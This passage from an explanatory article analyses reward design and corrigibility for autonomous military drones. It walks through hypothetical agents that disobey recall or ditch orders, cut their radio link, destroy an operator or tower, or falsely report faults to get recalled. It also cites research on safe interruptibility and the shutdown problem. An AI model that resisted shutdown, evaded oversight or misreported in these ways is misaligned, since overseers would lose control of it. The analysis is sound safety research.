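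A strict ranking of goals could have prevented this loss only by keeping the aircraft on the ground. A ranking determines which of its possible actions an aircraft takes, and this one could not stay in the air.

Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that a YFQ-42A has since fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

### What the Pentagon requires before fielding

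US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

The 2023 version requires realistic hardware and software testing. The tests must show that the system works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The system must also complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, or else stop or request further input from the operator. It must be robust enough to make failures unlikely and limit the harm they do.

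If developers change a system after its operational testing, they have to test it again to check that its safety features still work. Retraining a policy with a higher reward for landing would presumably count as such a change, even if the designers meant it to make the aircraft safer. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

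Under a rule that dates from the 2012 version, an uncrewed aircraft that carries a semi-autonomous weapon and loses its communications link must not start selecting targets that no authorised operator has chosen. Testers could check this by cutting the link at different points in an attack. The rule does not require the aircraft to return, so one that lost contact, held its fire and crashed in an empty desert would have obeyed it.

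The directive requires robustness in general, which partly covers recovery, but it sets no minimum recovery rate. Testers also need a way to judge a learned policy. In the video that TWZ reported on in 2024, Valpiani said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents in flight-critical systems. International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, but The Science Diplomat reported that they left open whether the rules would be binding.

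### What a few supervised flights can show

If each flight of an aircraft independently has the same chance p of failing, the chance of completing n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n flights without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance equal to 0.05.

| Flights without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the record |
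|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A policy with a recovery chance of 0.95 would complete 27 flights without a loss about a quarter of the time, so 27 perfect flights could not reliably distinguish it from a policy with a chance of 0.99. In the earlier example, the recovery chances for attacking one target and for going home differed by the same amount.

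The real-world evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The dogfight team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over its 21 flights, so no single version flew all 21. Planners choose test scenarios in advance, but an enemy would look for situations nobody had tested. When a safety pilot takes over, nobody learns whether the policy would have recovered by itself, so a cautious analyst would count every takeover as a possible loss.

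A small number of flights can still reveal common faults. A fault that occurs on one flight in five has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 21 flights, while one that occurs on one flight in 1,000 has a 2% chance. Live tests also show whether the software works with real sensors and controls, and expose errors in the simulator. Shield AI found that simulation and flight did not match exactly.

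Rare faults become important in a large fleet. Stassis (2026) reports in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* that the Air Force intends to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. If each flew 100 times a year, a fault that destroyed one aircraft per 1,000 flights would destroy 50 a year. Showing by flight tests alone that the loss rate was below one per 10,000 flights would take about 30,000 flights without a loss.

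Simulation can supply the number of flights needed, provided that flight tests have checked the simulator in the conditions that matter for recovery, including low fuel, damage, a closed runway and a target still within reach. The agents on the X-62A practised dogfights, missile evasion and intercepts, and a pilot handled the landing. Another 30,000 such flights would show a lot about how the agents fight, but not whether they would turn back in time.

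## Human orders: recall, abort and deliberate loss of the aircraft

On the X-62A, a pilot in the cockpit decided when a fight was over and flew the jet home, but the operator of an uncrewed aircraft can only send orders by radio. Some orders, such as a recall, bring the aircraft back sooner, while others put it at greater risk or deliberately destroy it. A reward function that covers only landings and kills gives no points for following orders. Even if it ranks recovery first, the aircraft will follow an order only when the ordered action already scores best.

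### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about a disobedient simulated drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*). In the story, the drone had to find surface-to-air missile sites and earned points for destroying them, but a human operator made the final decision on each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

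None of this happened, even in simulation. On 2 June the Society added to its page that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes Hamilton as saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that there had been any such simulation. Full Fact had no details of where the thought experiment came from. The story is therefore not evidence of how trained drones behave, but its reasoning about points can be checked with arithmetic.

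### Why each penalty leaves another route open

Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites, each worth 100 points, and the operator forbids four of the attacks. Obeying earns 600 points and destroying all ten sites earns 1,000, so any act that stops the refusals gains 400 points. A 1,000-point penalty for killing the operator outweighs that gain, but destroying the communications tower carries no penalty. If the designer penalises that too, the drone could fly behind a hill that blocks the signal, or fire before the operator has time to answer. The drone can still gain the 400 points through any method the designer has not penalised.

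A better fix is to award points for a kill only when the operator has approved it, so that a drone that silences the operator earns nothing for later kills. A penalty for forbidden attacks would be weaker, because the drone could avoid it by cutting the link before the operator's order arrives. Even with the approval rule, the drone could gain 100 points by making a doubtful target look like a missile site in its report to the operator.

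The story also depends on an unstated rule that the drone may fire unless it hears a "no". If the drone could fire against orders and still score, it could ignore the operator. If it needed a "yes" to fire, killing the operator would end its attacks. The Pentagon's rule on lost links rules this out, as long as the software enforces it, because a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact may not choose new targets on its own.

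A policy could learn such an attack only if the simulator contained an operator or a tower it could destroy, and if it tried destroying one during training. Most published air combat simulators contain no operator or tower. As designers add communications and ground stations for realism, they also add opportunities to learn this behaviour.

### The same story with recovery first

Now suppose the designer ranks a safe landing strictly above every kill. A refused attack hardly matters, because kills only break ties. A recall agrees with the top objective. In the three-option example, going home has the highest recovery chance, 0.99, so the aircraft goes home whether or not the operator recalls it.

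The agreement disappears under the less strict ways of putting recovery first. With a minimum recovery chance of 0.90, the aircraft attacks one target even after a recall, because the attack still meets the minimum and earns a kill. It does the same under a weighted sum that gives 2,000 points for landing and 100 for a kill.

An abort order cancels the attack, but it may also tell the aircraft to stay nearby and wait for a new task. If the reward function strictly ranks recovery above target kills, the aircraft would drop the attack and then leave instead of waiting.

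Other orders conflict with recovery. A commander may send a drone ahead of the main force to jam enemy radar, knowing it will probably be lost. An operator may tell an aircraft to circle while a damaged one catches up. If circling lowers the first aircraft's own chance of recovery from 0.97 to 0.94, a strict ranking makes it leave the damaged aircraft behind, even if that aircraft has a crew.

The conflict is sharpest when people want to lose the aircraft. Suppose damage leaves it with a 0.30 chance of reaching a runway, and the route crosses a town. The operator orders it to ditch in the sea. Ditching has a recovery chance of zero, so a strict ranking sends the aircraft over the town. If a landing earns 3,000 points, continuing to the runway is worth 900 points on average, while ditching is worth none. For the same reason, the reward always favors disobeying an order for flight termination,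 which deliberately ends a flight, for example by stopping the engine.

The designer could sensibly subtract points for endangering a town, but operators may have many other reasons to give up an aircraft, such as keeping its sensors out of enemy hands. Each reason would need its own penalty, and, as in Colonel Hamilton's story, the list would never be complete.

No choice of points for landings and kills can solve the problem. Imagine two flights that are identical except that on one of them the operator has ordered the aircraft to ditch. Every action has the same chance of a landing and the same expected kills on both flights, so it also has the same score, and the best action is the same. The operator, however, wants the aircraft to land on one flight and ditch on the other. The order itself has to enter the reward function, or a rule outside it. (An order can also carry information, for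 example that the operator has seen a missile launcher ahead. A policy might learn to heed such an order as a warning, but that would not help with an order to ditch.)

An aircraft rewarded only for landing may also score higher by switching off its radio link. Suppose weather and runway reports over the link raise its recovery chance from 0.965 to 0.97, but on one flight in a hundred the operator orders it to ditch. Its overall recovery chance is then 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.960, with the link on and 0.965 with it off, so a strict ranking favours switching it off. The link would have to add about one percentage point to the recovery chance to offset the ditching orders. Radio transmissions can also reveal the aircraft's position, which strengthens the incentive to switch the link off.

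The usual lost-link procedure adds to this incentive because it sends the aircraft home, which a strict ranking of recovery favours. A recovery-first drone could gain by cutting the link so that it could stop attacking, whereas Hamilton's drone cut it to continue.

The reward function therefore has to rank obedience separately, and above recovery, if the aircraft is to ditch when ordered to. Obedience also has to include staying in contact, because otherwise the aircraft could avoid disobeying orders by not receiving them.

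### Training that does not teach an aircraft to avoid recalls

A designer can send the operator's orders to separate software instead of the learned policy. That software then takes control and flies the aircraft home or into the sea. But if people interrupt the policy during training, it may learn to avoid situations where they interrupt it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. Fetching therefore earns only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider fetching more important.

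Recalls could have the same effect on an aircraft. Suppose an important target is worth 100 points and a minor one 60, and operators recall half the aircraft that approach the important target. Approaching it then earns an average of 50 points, so the aircraft learns to attack the minor target.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of an event in the world. During the interruption, the agent follows a separate policy, such as flying home. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not stop it from learning, in the long run, to act as though nobody would interrupt it again.

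Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action from the reward it brings and the value of what comes next:

- Q-learning uses reward + γ × the value of the *best* next action.
- Sarsa uses reward + γ × the value of the next action the agent *actually takes*.

Suppose that, in the aircraft example without discounting, a recall prevents the attack on half the flights. Q-learning still values the approach to the important target at 100, because it uses the value of the best next action, which is to attack. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken and gets 50. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, after an interruption, it learns from the action its own policy would have chosen.

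The proof for these algorithms assumes that there are finitely many situations, that the agent can reach each one from any other, and that it never stops trying every action. Some interruptions must therefore fail during training so that the agent can keep exploring, though the share that succeed can rise towards 100%. Such failures would be alarming in a real aircraft, though they are acceptable in a simulator. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily have the same property. PPO, which trained many of the agents described earlier, is one of these methods.

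Even where the proof applies, it only removes an incentive to avoid interruptions. The separate software still has to carry out the order, and the policy has no incentive to keep the aircraft within radio range. An aircraft that plans as though nobody will interrupt it may also be badly prepared for an interruption. For example, it would not save fuel in case it is ordered to wait for a damaged aircraft. Orseau and Armstrong say that interruptions an agent should prepare for may need a completely different solution.

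### When an uncertain machine lets people stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would leave its off switch alone without anyone forcing it to. In the model, the machine tries to maximise value for a human and is considering an action with value U to that human, but it is unsure what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off.

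If the human always decides correctly, waiting earns U when U is positive and zero when it is negative. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over what the machine believes. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks that U could have either sign.

Suppose destroying a missile site is worth 10 to the commander and destroying a civilian radar is worth −20. If the aircraft estimates a 70% chance that its target is a missile site and a 30% chance that it is a civilian radar, attacking immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting for an operator who always decides correctly has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e, the expected value of waiting is 7 − 13e, which is higher than that of attacking immediately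 as long as e is below about 46%.

| Aircraft's confidence that the target is a missile site | Value of attacking at once | Value of waiting for a perfect operator | Operator error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | None |

A confident machine defers only to a very reliable human. This is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. In other cases, the machine may be wrong despite its confidence.

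An ordinary reward function puts the aircraft in the bottom row. It sets fixed points for landings and kills, and the aircraft treats them as certain to match what the commander values. An order to ditch then counts as a mistake by the operator, and the aircraft scores higher by preventing the ditching. Ranking recovery strictly first doesn't change this, because the aircraft treats the ranking as just as certain to be right.

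To use the off-switch result, a designer would have to build an aircraft that pursued the commander's real preferences and treated orders as evidence about them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building an agent that pursues those preferences a difficult open problem, and instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts changes to it. Adding extra uncertainty would not avoid the difficulty, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine more uncertain than its evidence justified produced less value, and that the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from.

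The result also assumes that the machine can learn about U only from the human. If an aircraft could shut out the operator, inspect the target again with its own sensors and then decide, it might do that instead of deferring. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on how information flows as well as on how accurately the agent judges its own uncertainty. An aircraft also often sees things that its operator can't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown.

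*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that the best strategy can change when asking permission itself reduces the payoff. In the table, an aircraft that is 90% confident gains 2 by waiting for a perfect operator. If the radio call could reveal its position, with an expected loss of 3, the aircraft would attack without asking. At 70% confidence it would still ask, because waiting gains 6.

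The model assumes that switching off is harmless and gives it a value of zero, which is reasonable for a robot standing on a floor. But an aircraft in flight cannot be switched off harmlessly, and stopping the engine may be the right choice over the sea but a terrible one over a town. Operators therefore need several commands, and the aircraft has to be able to tell them apart.

### Ranking obedience above the task

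Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference an objective in its own right, so that it does not depend on the machine being uncertain. (A *corrigible* agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.) The agent has five objectives, in descending order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
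4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

The aircraft's task would include both recovery and kills. Recovery could outrank kills within that task, but an order to ditch would outrank recovery.

Nayebi implements the ranking as a weighted sum. If the task score lies between −1 and 1, and the smallest possible breach of the fourth objective scores −0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy the paper's conditions. Deference depends only on the agent's own choice, which scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. The difference is always 2, so a fixed weight can be large enough to put deference ahead of any task with a bounded score. The earlier finding that no fixed weight puts recovery first in every mission still holds, because an attack can lower the probability of recovery by an arbitrarily small amount.

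That guarantee covers a single decision. Over a whole flight, disobeying once might make more obedience possible later. For example, an aircraft could move without approval to get back into radio range, because it could then ask for approval fifty more times. Nayebi's proof limits the later gain using the factor γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 1 when γ is 0.5 and 99 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 0.5 or more, increasing only the weight on deference cannot satisfy the proof's conditions, because the possible later gains grow at least as fast. Air combat studies commonly use discount factors of 0.95 or more.

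Nayebi recommends capping the rewards in that case. Capping every step at the same value seems unlikely to help, because it limits the immediate loss as well as the later gains. But the proof assumes the worst case, so a policy outside its conditions might still obey. A designer could also avoid the trade by masking unapproved actions at every step, regardless of what they might make possible later.

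It is impractical for a controller that makes ten decisions a second to wait for approval of each one. The designer would have to require approval only for major decisions, such as starting an attack or leaving the area, and define which decisions are major. Nayebi's results are theorems, and the paper leaves continuous actions, such as those of robots, to future work.

Obedience also does not guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet all the conditions for a single decision and still do harm if the human approves everything. The proof that the agent is beneficial requires a vigilant human, who stops the agent whenever acting looks worse than stopping. An operator who is tired or supervising ten aircraft may not be vigilant.

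*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) ranks the instruction to shut down above the task, and argues that this is more tractable than ranking a moral rule there because the instruction is relatively clear. For an aircraft, "return to base now" similarly leaves much less to interpretation than "avoid unnecessary risk".

### An aircraft that tries to get itself recalled

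Ranking obedience first and recovery second gives the aircraft a new incentive to get itself recalled. It has to stay on its mission until someone recalls it, but it scores higher if the recall comes early. It could prompt a recall by falsely reporting an engine fault.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions about how an agent makes choices, the agent will try to get a shutdown button pressed if it prefers what happens after the press, and will try to prevent the press if it prefers what happens without it. If the button is a recall order, an aircraft scored mainly on kills would try to prevent the recall, and one scored mainly on landings would try to cause it.

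This is a good reason to rank truthfulness above recovery, as Nayebi does. The aircraft should still report a real engine fault, so forbidding it to do anything that might cause a recall would go too far. Thorstad likewise drops the requirement that an agent never encourage its own shutdown, since encouraging it may be right when the agent's actions would lead to disaster.

Thorstad also questions the theorem's assumption that the agent is indifferent to whether it has interfered with the button. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, yet drop it when its owner says so, because its preference depends on whether the owner has given the order. A designer could imitate this by rewarding a landing when there is no order to ditch and a controlled ditching when there is one. The aircraft would then have a reason to carry out an order it received. If landings earned more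 than ditchings, it might still gain by blocking the order, so the designer would also need to score interference with the link.

Thorstad mainly objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance, and that designers should establish how serious the problem is before accepting that loss. Some advanced language models have resisted shutdown in experiments. A typical flight controller has much less opportunity to resist, and keeping the radio and the override outside its control may be enough. Ranking obedience explicitly is easier to justify if the learned policy plans routes, manages communications or reports to the operator.

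### Forged orders, jammed links and conflicting commanders

If an aircraft obeys every order it receives by radio, an enemy who can forge orders can destroy it by telling it to ditch. Orseau and Armstrong assume that people can interrupt the agent only in ways its designers have specified, such as by sending a digitally signed message. A signature shows who created a message but not when, so an enemy could record a genuine recall and transmit it again the next day. The message therefore also needs a time or a serial number. These protections fail if the enemy has captured the control station.

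When an order is rarely given, even a few forgeries can make up a large share of the orders an aircraft accepts. If operators order an aircraft to ditch on one flight in 1,000, and an enemy gets a forged ditching order past the checks on one flight in 10,000, about one ditching order in 11 is false. The same rate of forgery would matter much less for recalls, which are more common and don't destroy the aircraft. A designer could reasonably accept a recall from one operator but require two people to confirm a ditching. However, there may not be time for a second confirmation if the aircraft is heading for a town.

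The aircraft also needs a rule for what to do when jamming cuts off its orders. If the rule permits new attacks, the aircraft can gain kills by losing the link, as in Hamilton's story. If the rule sends it home, an enemy can end the mission with a jammer, and a recovery-first policy gains by flying where reception is poor. If the aircraft carries out its last order, the commander cannot call off an attack already ordered. The commander can choose the least harmful of these rules before each mission. Under any of them, the designer can reduce the aircraft's opportunity to exploit the rule by keeping the radio outside the policy's control and masking routes that would take the aircraft out of contact without permission.

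A separate receiver for flight termination has the same weakness. Even if the policy cannot switch the receiver off, it can still block the signal by flying the aircraft behind a mountain. The rule must therefore also require the aircraft to stay within reach of the signal.

The air force has to rank the people who can give orders as well as the aircraft's objectives. Suppose a mission commander orders the aircraft to continue and a safety officer orders it to return. If both have equal authority, it disobeys one of them whatever it does, so the two options tie on obedience and the next objective determines which one it takes. If that objective is recovery, the aircraft would return, whoever gave that order. That might be the right choice, but the reward function would have determined it, not the chain of command.

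Some orders are mistakes. Robinson and Bridgewater note that Colonel Hamilton helped to develop the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance. Similar protection could stop an uncrewed aircraft from obeying an operator who misreads a map and orders it to descend into a hillside. But it would also block an order to ditch, which requires the aircraft to fly into the surface. The operator therefore needs a separate command for deliberate loss that turns the protection off and is hard to send by accident.
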